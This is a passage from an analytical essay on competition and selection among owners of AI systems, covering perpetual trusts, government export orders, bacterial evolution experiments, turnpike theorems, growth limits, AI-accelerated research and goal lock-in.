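Long tenures also make selection more reliable. If two equal owners have a volatility of 30% and one owner's goals give it a 5-point advantage in growth, that owner has a 70% chance of being ahead after 20 years and a 95% chance after 200. If successors change the goals every 20 years, the advantage rarely lasts long enough to outweigh luck. Long tenures therefore test fewer goals, but more thoroughly, and the winning goal might still produce slower growth than hundreds that nobody tried.

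A lack of new goals wouldn't necessarily make an owner fall behind, because it could still adopt better methods.

Legal changes have already lengthened some holders' tenures. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, a private trust could tie up property for roughly one lifetime plus 21 years. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and other American states have followed or now allow trusts that last for centuries. Control rights at some AI companies, such as those held by Anthropic's trust, also have no end date. A founder who stayed healthy until 150 could also put off succession for several generations.

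A perpetual trust still needs trustees, who die, disagree and reinterpret their instructions. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, set up a trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans, and it has controlled the Hershey Company for over a century. Hershey's original terms limited admission to white boys, but the school began admitting black boys around 1970 under legal pressure and later admitted girls. When the trustees tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them. The trust has kept control of the company, but courts and officials have had a say in how it uses that control.

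AI trustees might follow a founder's wishes more closely than human trustees would. The law generally requires a trustee to be a person or a company, but a founder could bind human trustees to accept an AI system's reading of the instructions. An obedient system would not retire or develop interests of its own. It would still have to decide questions the founder never considered, and a court could overrule it as easily as one overruled Hershey's terms.

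### Governments as the remaining threat

If AI owners escape death, division among heirs and household spending, they can still lose control through bad bets, faster rivals and force. So although violence probably wasn't the main source of turnover among the rich in the last century, it could become a main source among AI owners. Similarly, England's monasteries had no heirs, and some had kept their land for centuries, but Henry VIII closed around 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. He closed both well-run and badly run houses, all of which shared a type of goal.

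In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against an AI company. An order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters. The order was the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, 2026).

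The government first let Anthropic release the models to trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Thomas and colleagues, it had imposed them because it was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

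A single department can take such a step on its own. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. The order's legal basis is still uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law because it restricted the use of a model rather than the transfer of technology.

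Under the order, the government decided for almost three weeks who could use Anthropic's best models. The company kept the same owners, and the same people ran it with the same chips. If the government could do this whenever it chose, it would be at least a partial principal of every AI lab within its reach.

One order is too little evidence to tell whether such coercion would act as selection or as drift. If governments regularly restrict whichever company has the most capable models, being ahead will be a lasting disadvantage, and companies that keep officials on their side will tend to gain share. If the outcome depends on who runs the Commerce Department that year, coercion will mostly add luck. An owner that faced a 1% chance of confiscation each year, and that nothing else could remove, would last 100 years on average and have a 37% chance of surviving its first century. Owners in the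 same country might all lose control in the same year, leaving the government as a single principal in their place. Voters in a democracy could change that government's goals at the next election, whereas a dictator's goals might last for decades.

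## Whether competitors arrive at one strategy

Owners that survive bad bets, rivals and governments for long enough may come to resemble one another. They could converge in their means of growth, such as how much they reinvest and which chips they buy, and also in their ends, which are what they want the resources for. The leading AI labs already use similar means, since they all train large models on huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, but their founders have described quite different hopes for the technology. If competition makes only their means alike, it has little influence on which goals end up in control, but if it changes their ends too, the founders' goals may not last.

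### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and playing it again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, even in a million replays. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, thought that life could take any number of routes but would reach only a few destinations. His evidence was that living things often evolve the same adaptations independently, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* recounts.

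Microbiologists have run small versions of the experiment that Gould believed nobody could run. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and they have lived in the same glucose medium ever since. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations all 12 grow faster and have larger cells than the ancestor, and most have reached very similar fitness. Mutations have often spread in the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same spot within a gene.

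In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues used these populations to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. They took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations and used it to found three new populations, which lived on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The average change across all 36 new populations measured adaptation. Differences among populations with the same founder measured chance, and differences between the descendants of different founders measured history. The founders' fitness on maltose varied widely, but their descendants ended up with similar fitness. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended much more on chance and history.

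If an owner's growth corresponds to fitness, its ultimate goals may be more like cell size. Competition would then make owners grow at similar rates without giving them the same goals.

But even fitness can depend on history. Lenski's medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. One of the 12 populations evolved this ability after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 had done so by generation 65,000. The team had frozen samples along the way, so they could replay the successful population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its past. The ability reappeared only in replays that began at generation 20,000 or later, after the population had acquired mutations that made it more likely to evolve. Later work found that eating citrate would have been slightly useful at the start, but mutants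 that grew better on glucose would have outcompeted the citrate eaters.

An owner's best strategy might similarly depend on its earlier choices. It may see a rival prosper by designing its own chips, yet lack the engineers and supplier contracts that the rival built up over ten years. But owners can hire each other's staff and copy what works, so they should converge more than Lenski's bacteria did, since those populations live in separate flasks.

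Evolution can also be both repeatable and dependent on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes starving populations that acquired largely the same mutations, although many of these mutations helped only bacteria that already had certain others.

Convergence is more common among close relatives. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, are only distantly related. Both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Blount and colleagues conclude that different outcomes become more likely the longer two lineages have been apart. So two labs founded by former colleagues may converge more readily than a company and a state.

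The effects of old differences may also be harder to forecast. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, researchers took four wild strains of *E. coli*, made three mutant versions of each, and let 192 populations evolve for 2,000 generations in four environments. Both the strain's long history and the recent mutation affected later fitness, but only the mutation's effect was predictable.

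### One peak or several

Biologists picture these possibilities as a *fitness landscape*. Each point on the landscape is a combination of genes, or for an owner a combination of policies, and its height is how well that combination does. Selection pushes a population uphill in small steps. If there is only one peak, the population will eventually reach it from any starting point, but if there are several, it can get stuck on a low one where every small change lowers its fitness.

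In *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, Jain, Krug and Park (2010) analyse a landscape with three possible mutations. The fitness values below are illustrative but meet the paper's conditions.

| Mutations present | Fitness |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 |
| B or C alone | 1.10 |
| Any two | 1.21 |
| A alone | 1.25 |
| All three | 1.33 |

Mutation A is the best first step, but adding B or C to it lowers fitness from 1.25 to 1.21, so a population can get stuck there. A population that starts with B or C can keep improving until it reaches the highest fitness. In one set of simulations, populations of 10,000 got stuck on A in 19 runs out of 20, and populations of 1,000 in 11. A large population usually contains all three mutants at once, so A, the fittest, spreads. In a smaller one, B or C can spread before A appears. After 10,000 generations, the smaller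 populations were fitter on average. The larger ones regained the lead only after more than 100,000 generations, because they were quicker to produce the rare double mutants that can get past A.

The advantage of being small is temporary, and it doesn't occur on every landscape. Servajean and Bitbol (2022), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, find that average fitness in the very long run always rises with population size. They also generated random three-gene landscapes and looked at the first peak a population reached. The height of that peak rose steadily with population size in only about 40% of the landscapes with more than one peak. In about 30% of them, some intermediate size did best.

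A population of five climbs the fitness landscape poorly. By the Moran formula, it would take A first about 38% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. It would easily escape a lower peak, because a harmful mutation that reduces fitness from 1.25 to 1.21 has a 19% chance of taking over, compared with 20% for a neutral one. But a mutation leading down from the highest peak also has a 16% chance of taking over, so the population would not stay there. If AI owners changed their policies blindly, and better policies spread only when one owner replaced another, five owners would wander around the landscape instead of settling on its highest peak.

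Unlike bacteria, though, owners can plan. They can accept a loss now for a later gain, as a firm does whenever it builds a factory. This foresight makes them more likely to converge on the best strategy if they know roughly what it is, but if they have to guess, they may pursue different ones.

### The turnpike theorem

In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow worked out how a planner with perfect foresight could end up with as much as possible of a particular mix of goods. If the plan is long enough, the planner should move early to the mix of capital that grows fastest, stay near it for most of the time and switch to the desired mix only at the end. They compared this to driving between distant towns, where it is worth going out of one's way to join a turnpike, or motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) surveys the many results that have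 followed.

Suppose an owner already has the mix of assets it eventually wants. Its capacity grows by 15% a year with that mix, but would grow by 20% with the fastest-growing mix. The owner loses 10% of its capacity each time it switches. On any plan longer than about five years, it ends up with more capacity if it switches to the fastest-growing mix and switches back at the end. After 50 years it has nearly seven times as much as it would have had by staying put. An owner who wanted a quite different final mix would also hold the fastest-growing mix for almost all of the 50 years.

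In the classical version, which *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) states formally, the best path stays as close to the turnpike as we like except for a fixed number of periods at each end. For one broad class of problems, Trélat and Zuazua prove that the distance from the turnpike at time t, on a plan of length T, is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)).

The first term shrinks after the plan starts, and the second grows as the end approaches. If ν is 0.35 a year, each term halves about every two years away from its peak, so at ten years away it is 3% of that peak. Lengthening the plan from 100 years to 1,000 adds time only to the middle, when both terms are small. Rivals and governments watching a patient owner during those centuries would learn very little about its goals.

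The theorem covers planners who care about where they end up. An owner that wants to cure diseases this year has a reason to leave the turnpike now, and would lose share to more patient owners, as in Ramsey's model. There may also be more than one turnpike. For more complicated problems, Trélat and Zuazua prove only a local result for plans that start and end near a given turnpike, so the best path can depend on the starting point.

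Different attitudes to risk also limit convergence. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) gives conditions under which an investor with a long horizon chooses nearly the same portfolio as one with constant relative risk aversion. The two must have similar attitudes to risk at very high levels of wealth, though they can differ at lower ones. Samuelson's Dick and Harriet would never converge, because they disagree about risk at every level of wealth. The 2011 paper also finds that a fund manager who tries to serve all of a fund's members tends to act for the least risk-averse members. A company or state that answers to many people might therefore take more risk than most of them would like.

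### Christiano's case for patient altruists

In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI alignment, used similar reasoning to argue that competition need not reward selfishness, though people often assume it does. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and fight off attackers as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and can do these things first and be generous later.

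Christiano thought two things had hidden this so far. Animals follow drives and habits instead of planning backwards from a distant goal, and parents cannot reliably pass their values on to their children. Advanced AI could change both. Competition would then select for what he called "patience", favouring whoever cares most about the distant future.

The argument fits obedient AI systems well, since they could carry out a founder's long-term plan without losing track of its purpose. But patience is compatible with many different goals. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that Christiano's argument also requires the most patient people to have good values, and that fanatics can care about the distant future too.

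In Crawford's example, the altruists who care about the future start as 1% of the population and a group of fanatics as 0.2%, while everyone else thinks mainly of the short term. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5 per period, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1. The altruists' share peaks at about 20% after eight periods and then declines. At that peak, the fanatics already make up about half the population.

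Crawford assumes these rates and does not think any fanatical group would keep such an advantage forever. If fanatics and altruists were equally patient and able, neither would gain on the other, and the result would depend on luck and on how much each group held at the start. This supports Christiano's claim that competition is neutral, but not his hope that the future will be good.

Crawford also questions whether patience wins. People who care about the distant future may hesitate to act drastically, because they see more at stake and are less sure of the consequences and of their own values. Someone with short-term aims might grab power without such worries. But caution can prevent ruin, so it isn't clear which attitude would gain share over a century. Even altruists in full control might impose values they would have rejected on reflection.

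### Goals that slow their owners down

Christiano's argument relies on what he later called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever strategy works for anyone else. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) lists ways this could fail. An owner might refuse to lie or steal, or might have vulnerable people to protect. It might also care about the harm that the winning strategy causes. For example, an owner that would never use forced labour cannot copy a rival's use of it and make up for it afterwards, because avoiding it is part of what the owner wants.

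Carlsmith separates this problem from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. Rivals in an arms race would all prefer smaller arsenals, so they could in principle agree to limits. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to consume resources and expand. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would rather not burn it, but has nothing to offer the locusts in return for slowing down. Carl Shulman had argued in 2012 that wanting something besides expansion would be only a small handicap, because people who wanted to create happy lives could settle the galaxies first and create the lives later.

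A goal can also slow growth because it is hard to keep. An owner that cares what its successors want must choose and check them carefully. Suppose that each new generation of an owner's AI systems takes 12 months to build and raises its capacity by 20%, and that a month of checks must finish before work on the next generation starts. The checks then cut growth from 20% to about 18.3% a year, and after 50 years a rival of the same initial size that skips them is twice as large. If the owner could run the checks while it built the next generation, it would stay only a month behind.

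The careless rival's original goal may still do worse. If skipping the checks brings a 2% chance each year that its successors abandon the goal, the goal has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. On average, the capacity serving that goal would then be about three quarters of the capacity serving the careful owner's goal. An owner that didn't care what its successors wanted would do best. The assumption that AI systems obey removes most of the need to check them, but owners would still need to watch human heirs, executives and distant subsidiaries.

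### Expansion as an end in itself

The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, goes further and predicts that our descendants, if they evolve for long enough, will consciously value having more descendants above all. People now have a jumble of desires that led their ancestors to reproduce, but he argues that a simple, explicit goal would be a better guide to what works in a varied and changing world. He expects the same under any government, because selection would then favour whoever was best at winning its approval. His 1998 paper on space colonisation similarly concluded that settlers at the edge of an expanding civilisation would come to value whatever kept them there.

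Christiano and Hanson disagree more about motives than about behaviour. Selection acts on what owners do, so it affects a patient altruist and an owner who loves expansion for its own sake in the same way while both are expanding. Once the altruist starts to spend, it loses share to the owner that keeps expanding, though it may be getting exactly what it wanted. For example, an altruist that turns all its capacity into hospitals loses the competition for capacity but achieves its goal.

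Hanson's prediction also depends on a steady supply of new goals. Long tenures would limit that supply, so a love of expansion might never appear among five owners unless a founder had it from the start.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, warned in 2004 that competition could eliminate play, leisure and even consciousness if workers without them were more productive. Carlsmith's distinction between workers and the values that direct them partly answers this concern. An owner could employ AI systems that never rest or play, and use the proceeds to give people lives full of rest and play. But an owner that cares about the welfare of its workers, including any AI systems that can suffer, would have to spend resources on it that could have gone to growth.

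Bostrom thought that a single authority at the top of the world order could control such competition. Hanson agrees that a strong enough government could halt this kind of evolution, but he expects that the civilisation would then slowly decay, and he does not think halting it is worth that.

### What convergence would mean for the founders' goals

If owners adopt the same means and their goals don't affect growth, selection favors none of those goals. Each goal's chance of eventually controlling everything then equals its initial share, as under pure drift. If two of five equal owners were altruists, altruism would have a 40% chance, however fierce the competition.

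If owners with different goals converged on the same strategy, chance would also shift the balance between those goals more slowly, because the owners would gain and lose together. At a volatility of 30%, a correlation of 0.9 between owners' returns would lengthen a generation of owners from about 11 years to about 110, so the initial distribution of goals would change very little over several decades.

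But shared luck also makes small handicaps matter more. If one owner's moral limits reduce its annual growth by 1 percentage point, the same correlation cuts the crossover time from 1,800 years to 180. Selection against a principle that slows growth therefore works best among owners that are alike in every other way.

If several strategies are stable, the outcome depends on history. Suppose that an owner does better by publishing its AI models when most owners publish, because they can build on each other's work, and by keeping its models secret when most owners do. If three of the five owners happen to start by publishing, the other two have a reason to join them, and increasing returns could make the choice permanent. Hanson allows that some such equilibrium might reward both reproduction and other values, but doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for it over long periods.

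An accident like this need not change the owners' goals. The two secretive owners could start publishing and keep all their old plans. They would lose something only if they valued secrecy for its own sake or their plans depended on it. That might be true of a state that wanted military superiority, but not of an owner that wanted to fund orchestras.

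## How many doublings remain before growth meets its limits

Physical limits cap how many times an owner's capacity can double, so fast growth may leave little time for the advantage of a better strategy to compound. An owner whose capacity doubles every year would use up 13 doublings in 13 years, while one whose capacity doubles every 25 years would take 325 years.

The doubling is a better unit than the year during fast growth. To double in size, an owner has to build as much capacity as it already has, so it must decide again which chips to buy, where to put them and how much of its income to reinvest. A good policy helps with each doubling, however long it takes. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, an owner whose growth rate is 1.05 times its rivals' gains only about 0.15 percentage points a year on them. If everyone doubled yearly, the same advantage would be worth about 3.5 points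 a year. Faster growth would bring both the crossover and the end of growth sooner.

### Thirteen doublings to Earth's sunlight and 44 to the Sun's output

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power. Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 174,000 TW, or 8,700 times as much, so human energy use would reach that level after about 13 doublings. It would reach the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10^14 TW, after about 44 doublings from today's level.

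Heat could stop growth on Earth much earlier. Nuclear power adds heat to what the planet already absorbs from the Sun. After six doublings of energy use, that extra heat would reach about 1,200 TW, or 1% of the absorbed sunlight, and warm the Earth by roughly 2°C. Solar panels would avoid most of this problem, as would moving industry into space.

AI capacity can double more times than total energy use can, because AI now uses only a small share of that energy. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts of data centres that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e. At that ratio, the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by then would draw about 22 gigawatts, or a thousandth of human energy use. AI capacity could therefore double about ten times before it used as much energy as humanity does today. If chips also became a thousand times more efficient, it could double another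 ten times, for a total of about 64 doublings before it used the Sun's full output.

The galaxy's energy output is about 35 doublings beyond the Sun's, but even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Growth that depends on reaching new stars therefore has to slow down.

### What an edge is worth

If one principal's growth rate is higher than its rival's by a fraction a, it completes n(1 + a) doublings while the rival completes n. Its size relative to the rival therefore multiplies by

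2^(na).

Suppose luck changes each principal's capacity by 30% per doubling, independently of the other's luck. After n doublings, the lead in log capacity has a mean of na × ln 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(2n). The table assumes that the two start with equal capacity.

| Edge in growth rate (a) | Lead after 13 doublings | Chance of being ahead | Lead after 44 doublings | Chance of being ahead |
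| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 62% | 4.6 times | 71% |
| 10% | 2.5 times | 72% | 21 times | 86% |
| 20% | 6 times | 88% | 450 times | 98% |

One standard deviation of luck separates the two owners by a factor of about 4.6 after 13 doublings, when energy use reaches the sunlight Earth receives, and about 17 after 44, when it reaches the Sun's output. To match that luck, an edge needs to be about 17% over 13 doublings or about 9% over 44. The 20% edge is large enough in both cases. The 5% edge would need 150 doublings, far more than even the longer count of 64.

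The table's figures are based on the rival completing all its doublings, which overstates the largest leads. If the limits applied to two equal principals combined, the 20% edge would give a lead of about 5 times with the limit at Earth's sunlight and 180 times with the limit at the Sun's output.

The figure of 30% luck per doubling is an assumption, and some luck depends on elapsed time instead. Elections and earthquakes, for example, don't become more frequent when data centres are built faster. If all luck came at 30% a year and capacity doubled every seven months, luck would be about 23% per doubling, and the 5% edge would still need 87 doublings to match typical luck. Shared luck would make a bigger difference. With luck at 30% per doubling and a correlation of 0.9 between the two principals' luck, the 5% edge would need only 15 doublings.

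### Compute doubles every seven to nine months

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. This is close to the growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, but that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, had grown 4.6-fold. The number of doublings therefore depends partly on which capacity we count.

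At seven to nine months each, ten doublings would take six to seven and a half years, but money may run out first. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. At its recent growth of 70% a year, that spending would equal the world's entire output in less than nine years, after fewer than seven doublings. Better chips provide more compute per dollar, but compute cannot keep growing at this pace for much longer unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster.

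Differences in growth rate between owners are already large compared with those in the table. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew threefold, so OpenAI's log growth was 26% higher. If OpenAI kept that edge over a rival that started at the same size, it would be about ten times as large by the time the rival had doubled 13 times. But the edge would have to shrink as OpenAI came to use most of the world's compute.

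### AI that speeds up AI research

Owners can also gain capability without more chips or energy, by finding better algorithms. AI now does part of that work.

The evaluation group METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to measure the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included.

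METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

OpenAI's evidence is more uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. But it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its researchers' output of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research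 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models.

Whether this process could sustain itself depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the test is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, each doubling in the number of digital researchers makes the next possible, until some other limit stops the process. Estimates from past research suggest the return could be too low, though there is a good chance it is high enough.

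Competition between owners also depends on whether a discovery stays with the owner that made it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of the lead is knowledge that rivals could use immediately if it leaked. Such an advantage could be large but disappear within a few months.

### An industrial explosion

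Energy use will not double every year while people have to build the power stations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI systems and robots did all the work. He starts from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also produces. Using John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can expand, he estimates that it could double roughly every year with American methods of 2017 and no new technology.

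Today's economy grows far more slowly partly because new factories are of little use without workers to run them. About four fifths of output goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The first doublings would take longer, because the world has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output, or about five doublings.

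Sources differ on what would limit growth after that. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because a power plant takes longer than other capital to produce enough to replace itself. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suspected that the bottleneck would be advanced chip factories, but doubted that they would prevent fairly fast growth. The difference matters to owners because a firm that controls the scarcest input may outgrow one with better plans for everything else.

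Reinvestment would become a much larger advantage than it is now. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. If two owners started equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about 50 times as large as the second by the time their joint energy use grew from 20 TW to the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, after about 14 years. Typical luck over those years would separate them by a factor of only five. About thirteen doublings are therefore enough to select strongly for saving, but not for the details of investment policy.

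Binder expects most countries and companies to reinvest heavily for this reason, which would leave less variation for competition to select from. He also doubts that restraint could last, because a country that banned the robots would soon have a much smaller industrial base than a neighbour that allowed them.

Selection might also favour some kinds of government. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought discuss whether authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage in building industry, perhaps because they can override local objections to mines and power plants. Such an advantage could let a regime that was second to develop advanced AI still win the industrial race. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times of a week, at which 44 doublings would take ten months.

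### When size itself speeds growth

So far, a lead has grown only if its owner had a better strategy or better luck. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. If AI systems can do all the work, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output and improve the technology.

In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so from a starting size of Y₀ it reaches

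Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time t. The constant k measures how strongly size speeds growth. It is easier to see what this does to a head start by turning the equation upside down:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt.

Every economy's reciprocal, 1/Y, falls at the same rate, so the gap between two reciprocals stays constant. Suppose A starts at 1.1 and B at 1. Their reciprocals are 0.909 and 1, a gap of 0.091. By the time A has grown to 1,000, its reciprocal is 0.001 and B's is 0.092, so B has reached only about 11. A's 10% head start has given it 99% of the total within ten doublings of A's size. B could have avoided this only with a strategy that made its k at least 10% higher than A's.

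Under ordinary exponential growth, A would have stayed 10% ahead. Accelerating growth therefore makes the founder effect, and the effect of any early luck, much stronger.

One objection the essay considers is that countries trade, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other three quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would need more than half of the total to outgrow everyone else. This is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would grow more slowly at first. But if its output were doubling every year or even every week, it could recover quickly, and it might accept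 a few weeks of slower growth in return for dominance.

The most convincing objection, according to the essay, is that followers can copy the leader's technology. They can buy a machine and take it apart, train their own models on the answers of a leader's model, or hire spies. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. If American AI systems directed workers in German factories, many of the new robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

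A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the forum LessWrong expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do all the research, because no human will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The assumption that AI systems are obedient supports this argument, since they would not leak secrets against their owner's wishes, but rivals could still study the products.

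Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of their allies would later turn on them. If 51 of 100 equal owners cut off the other 49 and outgrew them, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or commitments enforced by AI systems could hold the group together.

A single company would have a harder time. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would need almost nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world. If rivals caught up in AI within nine months, its factories would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, roughly the rate the author expects initially, it would need to hold its monopoly for almost nine years and keep governments from stepping in. The author thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

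The forum essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* concludes that one company would win even if everybody could buy the same AI. Each investor's AI system looks for the highest return, and some happen to pick better ideas first. The fastest-growing company keeps buying into the next best market, and it doesn't become less efficient as it grows because it can copy its managers. Everyone with money left ends up holding shares in one conglomerate, in amounts that depend on their starting capital and early luck. After that, drift would stop, because the shareholders would all gain and lose together.

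### Lock-in

A lead in growth can still be temporary if technology has a ceiling, because the leader reaches it first and the others catch up later. Forethought points out that space could make the lead permanent, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth and the rest could be captured in space. A country with 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and it would keep that share even after other countries had caught up in technology.

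This would be a form of *lock-in*, a state in which competition can no longer change which people or goals are in control. In their influential paper *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI makes it possible to lock in goals. They argue that AI could preserve detailed goals almost perfectly, and that institutions made of AI systems could pursue those goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

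The argument relies on computers' ability to copy information exactly. An institution could store many copies of its goals in different places, compare them regularly and repair any that differ. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority would be corrupt about once in 100,000 checks. With 11 copies, a majority would be corrupt about once in two billion checks. When an unforeseen question arose, the institution could consult a stored copy of the original mind, which would remove much of the guesswork that a human trustee faces.

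Copying does not protect against an error in the original, because every copy would contain it. It also does not protect against more powerful outsiders, so Finnveden and colleagues' strongest case is an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, suggests that goals might also persist without a single ruler if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Several founding owners could then each keep what they had claimed.

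Goals could be locked in while shares of capacity still change, since five owners might preserve their goals perfectly and still take capacity from one another. Selection would then be more accurate, as with long tenures, but there would be no new goals for it to act on.

### Hanson's race between the stars

Hanson's 1998 paper on space colonisation, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes the opposite possibility, in which expansion keeps selection going. Colonists travel from one "oasis" of resources to the next. At each, they decide how long to stay and build, how many "seeds" to launch, and how far and how fast to send them. Those who reach new oases first can use untouched resources to launch more seeds. The speed of light prevents colonists who fall far behind from ever catching up. After many jumps, the colonists at the frontier are descendants of those whose choices kept them there,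 even if that meant using up nearly everything at each oasis.

This contest could last far longer than 44 doublings. Crossing the galaxy in jumps of ten light years takes 10,000 jumps. A type that starts ten light years behind but travels 1% faster takes the lead after about 1,000 light years, a hundredth of the way across. But once the leaders travel at more than about 99% of the speed of light, nobody can be 1% faster. Selection on speed would end there, although selection on how quickly colonists build and launch could continue.

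Hanson's model applies only if colonists differ and pass their differences on. If five owners sent out obedient AI systems with exact copies of their instructions, the frontier would have only five types, however many colonies they founded. The fastest of the five would win the frontier, but it might be far slower than the best possible type. Owners could also divide the sky in advance. Selection at the frontier would be strong if owners let their colonies experiment, but an owner that wanted to preserve its goals would have a reason not to allow it.

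### Selection after growth ends

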